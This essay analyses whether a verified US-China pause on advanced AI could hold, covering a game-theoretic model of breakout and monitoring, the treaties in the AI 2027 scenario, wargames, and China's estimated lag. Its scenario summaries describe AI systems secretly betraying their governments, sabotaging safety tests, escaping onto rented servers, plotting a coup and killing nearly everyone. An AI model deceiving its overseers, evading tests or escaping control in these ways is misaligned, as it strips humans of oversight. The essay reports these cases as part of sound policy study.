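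A decisive lead of six months can never support an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost, because six months is already shorter than the critical window. If the cost were only 13% lower, the agreement could start, and at half the cost it could last until about month 11.

An agreement is much harder to sustain if a two-month lead would be decisive. The parties would need six times as much monitoring as with a 12-month lead, and at the baseline cost each would spend 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. The cost per unit would have to fall by more than 70%, to below about 7.8, for the agreement to begin. It would have to fall below about 4 for the agreement to last a year, and below about 2 for it to last two years. After two years, the response window would be 16 days.

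These figures don't rule out such an agreement, since nobody knows what η would be for real inspectors. The highest workable cost per unit is proportional to the length of the window. If people who had thought 12 months would be decisive came to believe that two would be, the effect would be the same as making inspections six times as expensive.

The case of equal rivals is also relevant to a contest between the United States and China, in which one side is ahead, because the leader can break out too and the follower then has to respond in time. Gan's main example assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond, however long the pause has lasted. If the leader's growing compute also shortens this window, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 12.4. If the leader needed only two more months of progress to dominate the follower, the follower would have only two months to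 respond on the first day. At the baseline cost, the agreement would then fail at once because the leader would be tempted to break out, however far behind the follower was.

A follower with more compute would also shorten the agreement. The follower in the main example does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and gets the rest of its progress from diffusion. If diffusion supplied 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, and its own research made up the difference, it would need 7.6 months to catch up at the start of the agreement, which could then last only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and learning nothing from the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could then begin only if monitoring were cheaper.

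### An overtaken leader may still finish first

Gan acknowledges a complicating case in which the follower breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader, noticing nothing, waits until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

The reason is the compute the leader built up while it waited. After 36 months it has 64 times as much as at the start, which makes its research eight times as fast. It finishes what would have been 18 months of work in less than four months. The follower has had nobody to learn from since it took the lead. At the same level of capability and on the same date, its research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed.

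If a decisive advantage goes to whoever reaches the most powerful AI first, this follower's breakout is therefore not decisive, even though nobody detects it. It succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead in the roughly two years before the leader restarts, for example to force concessions or prevent the restart. Gan's equations don't address whether AI a little better than the leader's frozen systems could provide enough military and political power to do this, but the payoff of 3.2 depends on the assumption that it could.

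The leader's very fast recovery is also dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that compute left unused for capability research during an agreement is "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very rapid advance once the agreement ends. An overtaken leader that used its compute to recover as fast as in Gan's model would have only a few months to find out whether its new systems were safe.

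### Safety research and the fear of catastrophe

Making an agreement more valuable can make it last longer. To do this, Gan mainly proposes that both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. In the model's baseline, the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. If the follower matched the leader during the pause, the simulated chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%.

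Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout is slightly less tempting and each government will pay slightly more for monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The cut would help less where a very small lead is decisive. With the same payoffs, the highest workable η for a two-month lead rises only from 7.8 to about 9.9.

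It is awkward to use a result from the simulation in the payoff table, because a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe in the simulation and a 40% chance in the table. When Gan solves the game with the simulation's own risks, there is no workable agreement for the first six months. A race would be so dangerous that a government which discovered a breakout would rather let its rival win than restart its own programme. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The agreement can hold only between month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to be believable, and month 10.4, when the response window has become too short.

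If full-speed development by one country has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the governments have less reason to accept the cost of an agreement. The agreement can hold only until month 0.1 (about three days) at the baseline cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

Lowering the risks in the payoff table has a similar effect. Halving all three chances of catastrophe raises the critical window from 6.9 months to 17.8, which is longer than the window on the first day. If governments see no risk, it rises to 54 months. These are original calculations with Gan's formulas. Both countries have to consent, so one government that isn't very worried is enough to prevent an agreement, unless the more worried one offers to pay the other's share of the monitoring, which the game doesn't allow.

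Raising the value of control from 4 to 20 leaves the critical window almost unchanged, at 6.7 months. A breakout becomes much more tempting, and inspectors would have to find 62% of breakouts in time instead of 32%. But a catastrophic race would also destroy something more valuable, so each government would give up much more to avoid one. At an intermediate value of 10, however, the window is 8.7 months, and the agreement would end within the first year. This partly answers the worry that no agreement can hold if control is valuable enough, but only for governments that think a race might destroy that value and expect to keep half of it by cooperating.

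### How far to trust the dates

Gan's game omits several problems that would make a real agreement harder to maintain. In the game, every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would sometimes mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project, and the accused government would deny true accusations as firmly as false ones. The other side would then have to decide how to respond to ambiguous evidence, as a government considering sabotage must.

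The only downside of monitoring in the model is the resources it uses. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can threaten a country's security, for instance by showing an enemy what to attack. The model leaves out this risk, which might lead a government to refuse inspectors even if they were free.

Compute may grow more slowly than Gan assumes, which would make the last workable date later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute is growing about fourfold a year, which matches a doubling every six months. But the world's total stock only tripled in 2025, and a few companies cannot outgrow the rest of the world for long. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling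 every nine months. For equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula puts the last workable date at month 12.4 if compute doubles every six months, about month 17 if it doubles every nine months, and about month 22 if it doubles once a year.

The parties could also limit compute directly. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* raises the possibility of a version of Plan A that relies mainly on such limits, and suggests that it would be easier to enforce. If compute stopped growing, the response window would stop shrinking. This would not be enough if a two-month lead were decisive, because the window would already be too short on the first day.

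The numbers do not apply directly to Plan A, because its pause would last five years and begin when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Gan's pause begins at the Automated Coder, which comes 18 months of full-speed work before that level.

The agreement may fail even when both of Gan's conditions hold. If each government expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every date. In this model, cooperation is therefore possible until month 18.9 but not guaranteed.

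The game also treats each review of the agreement separately. At month 12, for instance, each government values cooperation at 2.5, as though the pause would run its full 36 months. A government that expected the agreement to break down at about month 19, as Gan's paper calculates, would value cooperation less and might leave or cheat well before then. Gan notes that the model does not cover repeated renewals, which could also make cooperation easier.

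Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart as one way to avoid this problem, and the example implies roughly how early it would have to be. At month 18.9, the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. If the pause were planned to last about 25 months, the leader would be due to restart before a breakout begun after month 18.9 could overtake it, so the parties would never reach a point where they could no longer deter one. This works only if the leader would need as long as Gan assumes to turn its own breakout into a decisive lead.

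## AI 2027 and wargames: how fictional deals treat the temptation to break out

Gan's model reduces each government to a few payoffs. Scenarios and wargames can include what it leaves out, such as an election, a spy in a laboratory or a president who dislikes compromise. In a wargame, people play governments or companies and decide what to do as events unfold. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario that follows an imagined race between the United States and China month by month. In both of its endings, the rivals eventually sign a treaty, even though both believe that a small lead could be decisive.

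### What a scenario can show

Writing a detailed story is a good way to find gaps in an argument. Authors who have to describe every month will notice if a government signs something in July that it had strong reasons to refuse in June. A story without such gaps shows that its events are consistent with one another, but not that they are likely. Extra detail makes a story less probable, even though it makes the story easier to picture. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening.

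Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that much of the scenario is guesswork. They are less confident about the part after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research and past trends become a poorer guide. In the story, AI goes from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything in about a year. They think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as roughly the most likely single course of events, although their median forecast for human-level AI is somewhat later.

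The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular result. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful alternative, and found it harder because they had to steer a bad situation towards a good outcome. The treaty in the slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence that rivals would agree. The team recommends neither ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they instead recommend Plan A, a "verified slowdown" lasting many years.

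### Two months at 25 times normal speed

By August 2027 in the story, AI systems do most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. China has merged its best developers into one project, which is two months behind. Defence officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI capability will soon become critical gaps in military capability. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies, so it expects to fall further behind. It would like a treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats fail because Washington would rather extend its lead.

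The premise depends on what AI 2027 calls a research progress multiplier, which measures how much faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI than it would without. In August the American multiplier is 25 and the Chinese one is 10. At the American pace, a two-month lead is worth 50 months of research without AI, or just over four years.

This figure is probably too high even under the story's assumptions. If the American multiplier was 10 when American AI was at China's current level, and rose steadily to 25 over the next two months, the lead is worth about 35 months of progress at normal speed. The multiplier also applies only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for about half of current AI progress and additional compute for the other half. If the compute half continues at its normal speed, two months at a multiplier of 25 produce about 26 months of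 overall progress. An army with AI two years ahead of its enemy's might still have a large advantage.

Without the acceleration, however, a two-month lead is worth only two months of research at the normal pace. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* argues that developers would still have to wait for experiments and would have too little compute to test all their ideas. It estimates that AI able to do any coding task would make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast. A two-month lead would then be worth about two and a half to six months at the normal pace.

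A lead that looks enormous in months of ordinary research may still be temporary, because fast research also uses up ideas sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a line of work that people would exhaust in five to ten years. AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. The Americans, with a multiplier of 25, would take between two and a half and five months, and China, with a multiplier of 10, would take between six months and a year. If the Americans had found nothing new by then, China would catch up.

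The review also doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive in a world with nuclear deterrence, though it accepts that believing a lead would be decisive might be enough to start an arms race. Only measurements can settle whether the multipliers are realistic.

### Why most of the offers fail

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them. In the race ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system; in the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down. The table lists the main points at which the two countries might make a deal. Figures such as 25× are research multipliers.

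| Date in the story | Ending | Who is ahead | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Both | United States by two months, 25× against 10× | China's overtures fail |
| November 2027 | Race | United States by three months | China offers major concessions for a pause, and the US president refuses |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | Neither in capability, but OpenBrain has five times the compute | Diplomats discuss a deal, but the governments do nothing |
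| February 2028 | Slowdown | United States, 200× against 150× | The US president rejects a compromise and tries to win |
| July 2028 | Slowdown | United States | The countries sign a treaty |
| 2029 | Race | Unclear, as both are heavily armed | The countries sign a treaty |

On three of these dates, American leaders choose to press their advantage instead of making a deal. In November, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" A reviewer in Inference Magazine finds this extremely unrealistic, arguing that great powers value strategic balance, would be frightened by anything that threatened deterrence, and would want to verify each other's capabilities. If so, a deal would be easier to make than the story suggests. But governments learned this caution in a nuclear rivalry that neither side could expect to win outright, and they might behave differently if they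 thought one side could win.

December 2027 comes closest to the situation Gan models. The two countries have AI systems of similar capability, and both have been working on ways to check an agreement. China fears that America's extra compute will soon give it an insurmountable lead, and is considering war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither believes the available technology can guarantee the other's honesty. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not have the two governments sign an ordinary verified agreement at this point, even though they were steering the story towards a good outcome.

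Such an agreement would probably be difficult because AI research moves so quickly in the scenario. By February, the research multipliers are 200 for the United States and 150 for China, so each month of racing adds about 50 months of ordinary research to the American lead. A project that broke out of a pause at a multiplier of 200 would complete nearly four years of ordinary research in a week. A secret project would have fewer chips and run more slowly, but inspectors might still have only days or weeks to find it, compared with months in Gan's main example.

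### Replacing the chips in stages

Both treaties depend less on a quick response because they are supposed to make a breakout physically difficult. The one signed in July 2028, which AI systems negotiate for the two governments, covers chips. Factories switch to making chips that reveal any tampering and can run only AI that complies with the treaty. Over several months, each country replaces its old chips and the AI systems on them. The two countries follow matching schedules so that neither can gain by stopping halfway, and international monitors check that both keep to them.

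The new chips run Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI system that enforces the treaty regardless of any later orders. Once it runs on a large majority of chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to overcome much of its own computing power, so the monitors do not have to find every old chip.

Replacing the chips in stages partly addresses the breakout problem. Suppose two equal countries each have 100 old chips and replace them ten at a time. If one secretly skips the first step, it has 100 old chips to its rival's 90, an advantage of 11%. If it skips the ninth step instead, it has 20 to its rival's 10, and if it skips only the last, it has 10 and its rival has none. So if the countries were scrapping their chips without replacing them, cheating would become more tempting towards the end.

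The treaty's replacement chips help enforce it. A country that cheats at the last step has 10 old chips against 190 new ones, so a breakout is hopeless. The danger is greatest at the beginning, when few new chips exist, but cheating on a single step then gains a country very little. The countries can deter cheating sooner by replacing their most important chips first. Powell's analysis of gradual concessions supports this step-by-step approach, since small shifts in power give neither side much reason to fight.

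The example assumes equal countries, but the United States in the story is much stronger. If it still has about five times China's compute, and both replace the same share of their chips at each step, it keeps five times as many old chips as China until the end. The schedule stops either country from improving its position by cheating, but it doesn't restrain a country that was already strong enough to win, as the US president believed the United States was in February.

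The president has a different reason to sign in July. China's AI system does not share its government's aims and has secretly offered to betray that government in return for a share of the resources in space. The American system tells the White House about this offer, while the Chinese leaders hear only about a mutually acceptable peace. The United States has no reason to break out because the secret terms already give it most of what it could win. In 2030 a coup planned by the AI systems brings down the Chinese government, and a world government under American control follows.

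The treaty in the race ending is a sham of a different kind. The two countries agree to stop their arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a joint successor, running on hardware that the old systems design. Monitors watch the Americans replace every chip that runs the old system, and China does the same. But the old systems were already pursuing their own goals and have built the successor to serve them. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone. AI 2027 does not say what either government could have gained by defecting, and by 2029 neither really controls its own AI.

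No government in either ending of AI 2027 signs a treaty and then runs a secret AI project. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly remove the breakout problem by giving AI systems the decisive role and by imagining chips that cannot run forbidden AI. In both endings, monitors can confirm that a country has replaced its chips, but at least one government is wrong about what the new system will do. The two governments would still need a way to check the design of those chips and of the AI on them, and the scenario includes none that works. In June 2028, American diplomats try to warn China about its AI. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to show them the system, but agree to run American-designed tests themselves. The tests find nothing wrong, and the Americans suspect that the Chinese AI sabotaged the tests.

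### Three shorter stories

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) sketch three futures in a paragraph each. They offer these as plausible examples of when verification might be useful, not necessarily as their main predictions.

In the first story, the United States and China have national AI projects. An AI system escapes, copies itself onto rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The two governments delete it, and both conclude that AI development is heading for catastrophe. Each still worries that the other will race ahead, so they agree to restrict the size of new training runs and to verify compliance. The attack makes a breakout less attractive, and verification is meant to deal with the remaining temptation. This is an ordinary agreement between governments, but the story is too short to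 explain how quickly inspectors would have to find a hidden training run, or what would happen if they found one.

In the second story, the United States is far ahead, with about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues. To avoid a conflict that might become nuclear, the United States accepts an agreement that mostly consists of China monitoring American AI. China gives up very little in return, and may even receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. The agreement deals directly with the leader's temptation to break out, because inspectors can concentrate on the United States when China has too little compute for a large secret project.

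The agreement exists only because American leaders take the threat of war seriously. In *AI 2027*, China makes vague threats of the same kind in February 2028, but the president presses on. He reasons that China may not fight and that a deal would still be possible before a war became nuclear. Both reactions are believable, but neither story provides evidence about how leaders judge such threats, so a reader can't tell from them which reaction is more likely.

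In the third story, set in the 2030s, an American company has already built a superhuman AI that does what its developers intend. It runs a worldwide monitoring system to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The race is effectively over before the agreement begins, so no rival could win by breaking out. Other countries would still have to trust the system enough to let it operate.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification methods designed today would work once superintelligence exists, and think trying to design ones that would is probably futile. Many of the methods rely on hardware being slow to replace, but a superintelligent system might find new ways to make advanced chips or break encryption. This is a serious problem for *AI 2027*, where both treaties come after superintelligence.

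### What players do in wargames

In a wargame, several players decide whether a deal holds, rather than a single author, and any of them can lie, refuse or change their mind. The main published evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build AI that would radically transform the world. Typically, four teams play governments and technology companies for four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

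Players repeatedly reached international agreements in these games, but the agreements were fragile. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, players found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. The study's summary gives no count of the agreements reached or broken, so "common" could mean a third of the games or nearly all of them. The findings come from what the game's three lead facilitators recalled when an independent expert questioned them, and people tend to remember a dramatic betrayal better than an agreement that held. The designers also built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so how often players raced is not evidence that real governments would.

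In the wargames, several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Players stole AI models or research secrets in most games, which may help explain why the leader rarely got there alone. If real leads were equally hard to keep, a breakout would be less rewarding than *AI 2027* assumes.

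When a race did divide the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect roughly this in their argument about sabotage, but the facilitators came away much more worried that a race could lead to war. They also came to believe that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would give each side less reason to race out of fear, but it would be hard to enforce against a winner. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how it might fail.

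In *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises run by the research organisation RAND, participants play senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. In one scenario, their recommendations depended on what they thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Because all the participants play Americans, the exercises can show when US officials might want a deal, but not whether China would accept one or whether either country would keep it.

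The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises. Wargames were among the sources for *AI 2027*, so a game that ends the same way as the scenario is not independent support for it. No one seems to have published a count of how often these games produce a deal or how often players break one.

One player has described two of the games. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player thought realistic. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China took that role, the other players behaved more as one might expect, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer the US, which was ahead and unconcerned, and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. This game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and another participant thought China should have pushed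 harder for an early deal.

As in *AI 2027*, the result depended mainly on whether the leading country wanted an agreement. The designers decided that when they wrote the roles, so the games cannot show how likely a leading country is to want one. The player mentions no attempt to cheat during the successful pause.

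## Would a lead of a few months be decisive?

Whether a leading country wants an agreement depends partly on what it thinks its lead is worth. The story *AI 2027* assumes that AI makes research 25 times as fast, so a two-month lead equals years of ordinary research. A real lead of a few months would be decisive only if it produced a large gap in capability and the leader could turn that gap into military or economic power before its rivals caught up or attacked. That power would also have to protect the leader from nuclear retaliation.

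### How far behind China is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind the best American ones. Many of these measure open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which no existing model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. This method favors open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

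The average gap in score was 8 points, which the leading models take roughly six to seven months to gain. In the same data, OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the strongest models of January 2025, scores 141.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 159.4, a gain of about 14 points a year. Two other estimates of the Chinese lag are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven.

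The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately in July 2026. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months before it. It got as far as a model almost seven months older in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

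But GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used the newer GLM-5.3 to estimate the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this estimate doesn't show that the lag had grown again.

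Estimates in percentages look much more dramatic. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Yet on another index the gap was 28% in late November, when the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

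The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of tests, because easy tests make unequal models look alike. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that most of them achieved 100% functional accuracy, although the price of the work ranged from about $4 to $49. A test like this can show that a cheaper Chinese model is good enough for a business, but not which country is closer to a decisive military advantage.

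The estimated lag in months may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't practise on, as on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open-weight models badly. American developers also withhold some of their strongest systems, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to Tom's Hardware, new US restrictions on renting chips and better defences against copying could widen the Chinese lag to nine months.

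### Whether AI research is compounding

A six-month lag would matter more if AI progress accelerated, because more progress would fit into those six months. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles researchers' productivity. If the next generation needs three times as much work as the last, it takes 50% longer to arrive. If it needs only one and a half times as much work, it arrives in 25% less time.

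Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this feedback will favour the United States, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI systems will do more and more of the research. But the paper asserts this compounding advantage without measuring it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions on China that it recommends. The paper's most striking figure is that the Firefox team, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as its monthly average in 2025. This shows that AI can greatly speed up this kind of work, which is a different task from inventing better ways to train AI, and some of the gain may come from clearing a backlog.

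Strong compounding should eventually make the best models improve faster and faster, and a leader with much more compute should pull away. Neither was clear in the public data by May 2026. In Epoch AI's scores, the best models gained about 16 points a year between January and August 2025, and about 13 points a year from then to April 2026. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the drop is not evidence of a slowdown, but there is no obvious acceleration either. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours, yet Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose only from three months to four.

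Copying could hide the second sign, however. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers benefit from following closely behind American ones. They can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training materials more cheaply, or benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

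This estimate matters for a breakout because a secret American project would release no models for China to learn from. Its lead could therefore grow to about twice the present one even if American research went no faster. A secret Chinese project, like the follower in Gan's model, would have nobody left to learn from once it passed the paused American models.

### From better AI to usable power

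Software offers the fastest way to use a lead. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new ability in targeting, hacking or drone swarm control "in weeks, not years". Planning might be another quick route. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes military traps that look like opportunities unless the victim thinks far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only at the twelfth step, an AI system that plans 12 steps ahead can set it for an opponent that plans ten. This advantage appears suddenly and requires no new weapon.

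Attackers can use a lead in hacking immediately, but the advantage might be incomplete because defenders can use the same abilities, as the Firefox repairs showed. AISI's simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so success there doesn't establish that AI could disable a well-protected military network.

A country that is behind in AI can still attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The country with the better AI might therefore find more weaknesses but reveal some of them to its rival by fixing them.

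Physical weapons take longer. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth five years of research at the normal pace. A navy would still have to build the sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and learn to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom the OpenAI team interviewed, thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

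Economic power would also take time to build. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the same team that a country that secretly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car could dominate the world economy. But it would have to build the power stations and car factories first, and other countries would notice them.

A lead can survive slow production, because the rival's factories are slow as well. If both countries need a year to build a weapon and one starts six months earlier, it will have the weapon to itself for six months. However, its rival may anticipate the weapon and have time to prepare a cheaper countermeasure, or to attack before the weapon is ready.

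It is also uncertain how far ahead a country would have to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI development as a series of capability levels. AI at level 30 might allow its owner to dominate a country at level 15 without giving it much power over one at level 29. AI that gives a country an advantage over today's weapons therefore may not give it an advantage over a rival that is only a few months behind.

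Even Anthropic's case for American leadership does not depend on a lead of a few months being decisive. Anthropic describes a lead of 12 to 24 months as enormously advantageous, and says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line. In Gan's model, at the baseline monitoring cost, an agreement could last about a year or more if a lead had to be at least 12 months to be decisive, but could not begin if six months were enough.

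### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country with much better conventional weapons may still be unable to dictate terms to a nuclear power. As Patell and Guest point out, it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which is hard. For example, if a rival had 500 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack destroyed 95% of them, and missile defences stopped 90% of the rest, two or three would still get through, and each could destroy much of a city.

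AI might help an attacker get closer to complete success. It could find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, or disable the communications that leaders need to order a launch. Submarines are harder to find, which is why the United States, Britain, France and Russia rely on them to survive a first strike. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to use AI to separate a submarine's faint magnetic signal from background noise. AI might also help discover materials for more sensitive detectors, although researchers have not yet confirmed a breakthrough.

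The same technology can help a submarine hide. Underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and false images could mislead an enemy's detection systems, according to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. If ten submarines hid among 90 convincing decoys, an attacker would have to destroy all hundred targets at nearly the same time to be safe. Advantages in this contest are likely to be brief, according to the analysis, and hard to judge while they last.

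A nuclear power could also respond by changing how it would launch its weapons. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system that would pass launch authority to lower levels if an attack cut off the country's leaders. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. A country could probably adopt such precautions faster than it could build a new fleet of submarines. They would make a disarming attack less attractive but would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

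A losing state would have other options short of destroying cities. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler mentions detonating nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere off an enemy's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anybody. A desperate government might gamble that its enemy would respond in the same way rather than attack its cities. To be secure, the leading state would have to prevent such an attack too.

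A disarming attack could still succeed. A sufficiently advanced AI might find all the submarines, see through the decoys and disable the launch systems at the same time. But while the attacker could test each of these abilities separately, perhaps on its own submarines and networks, it could not rehearse the whole attack on the rival before carrying it out.

### Whether rivals would catch up first

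A secret project could keep its lead only if rivals did not learn its secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five would protect them against the best-equipped foreign intelligence services, and developers could not reach it in a few months. Spies who stole the finished model might erase most of the lead at once.

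The thief would still need skilled people and enough chips to run the model. If the United States kept 16 times as much compute, China would have an equally capable model but could run only one copy for every 16 that the United States could run. Whether the stolen model would be enough to prevent domination depends on whether the decisive advantage comes from a particular discovery, such as a way to find submarines, or from doing a great deal of research quickly.

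### Beliefs about the prize

Governments would have to decide whether to break out of an agreement, or whether to stop a rival, long before they knew how much of an advantage a lead would give. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counts. A government that believes this may break an agreement for an advantage that turns out to be temporary or useless. Its rival could mistakenly attack a project that would never have produced a decisive weapon.

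Both mistakes are easy to make because nobody can observe the threshold directly. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air, but some senior US officials would not believe the Americans had lost their monopoly until they saw further evidence. The Modern War Institute's analysis predicts no equally clear sign when a country first builds superintelligence, and says people may take time to recognise it.

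A rival may also misjudge who would control the new system. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as part of American state power. A private American project might therefore alarm Beijing even if Washington knew little about it.

Drexler argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning an AI arms race. New methods may remove the need for large amounts of compute, and a rival may have made its own discoveries or already broken into the leader's systems. Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation had access to important American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023. If a war began, AI systems might use weapons and tactics that neither side had seen before.

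Such doubts can deter a breakout. In the earlier example of a permanent breakout, cheating is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. Suppose a government is 80% sure it could complete a secret project before its rival responded, but sees only a 50% chance that the result would be decisive. Its overall chance of success is 40%, so it does better to keep the agreement. If it were certain the result would be decisive, its chance of success would be 80% and it would break out.

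The deterrent effect disappears if the prize is large enough. With the larger prize of 21, this government would still be tempted at 40%. Drexler's argument shows that confidence in victory would be unjustified, but an ambitious government might gamble anyway, and leaders can be confident without justification.

Doubt can also restrain the threatened country. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary of the United States might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the Americans are about to obtain one, and that they would use it to destroy the adversary's independence. If it gave each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the risk of losing its independence at one in eight. It might also expect any American advantage to be temporary. Both beliefs make a preventive war less attractive, particularly against a nuclear power.

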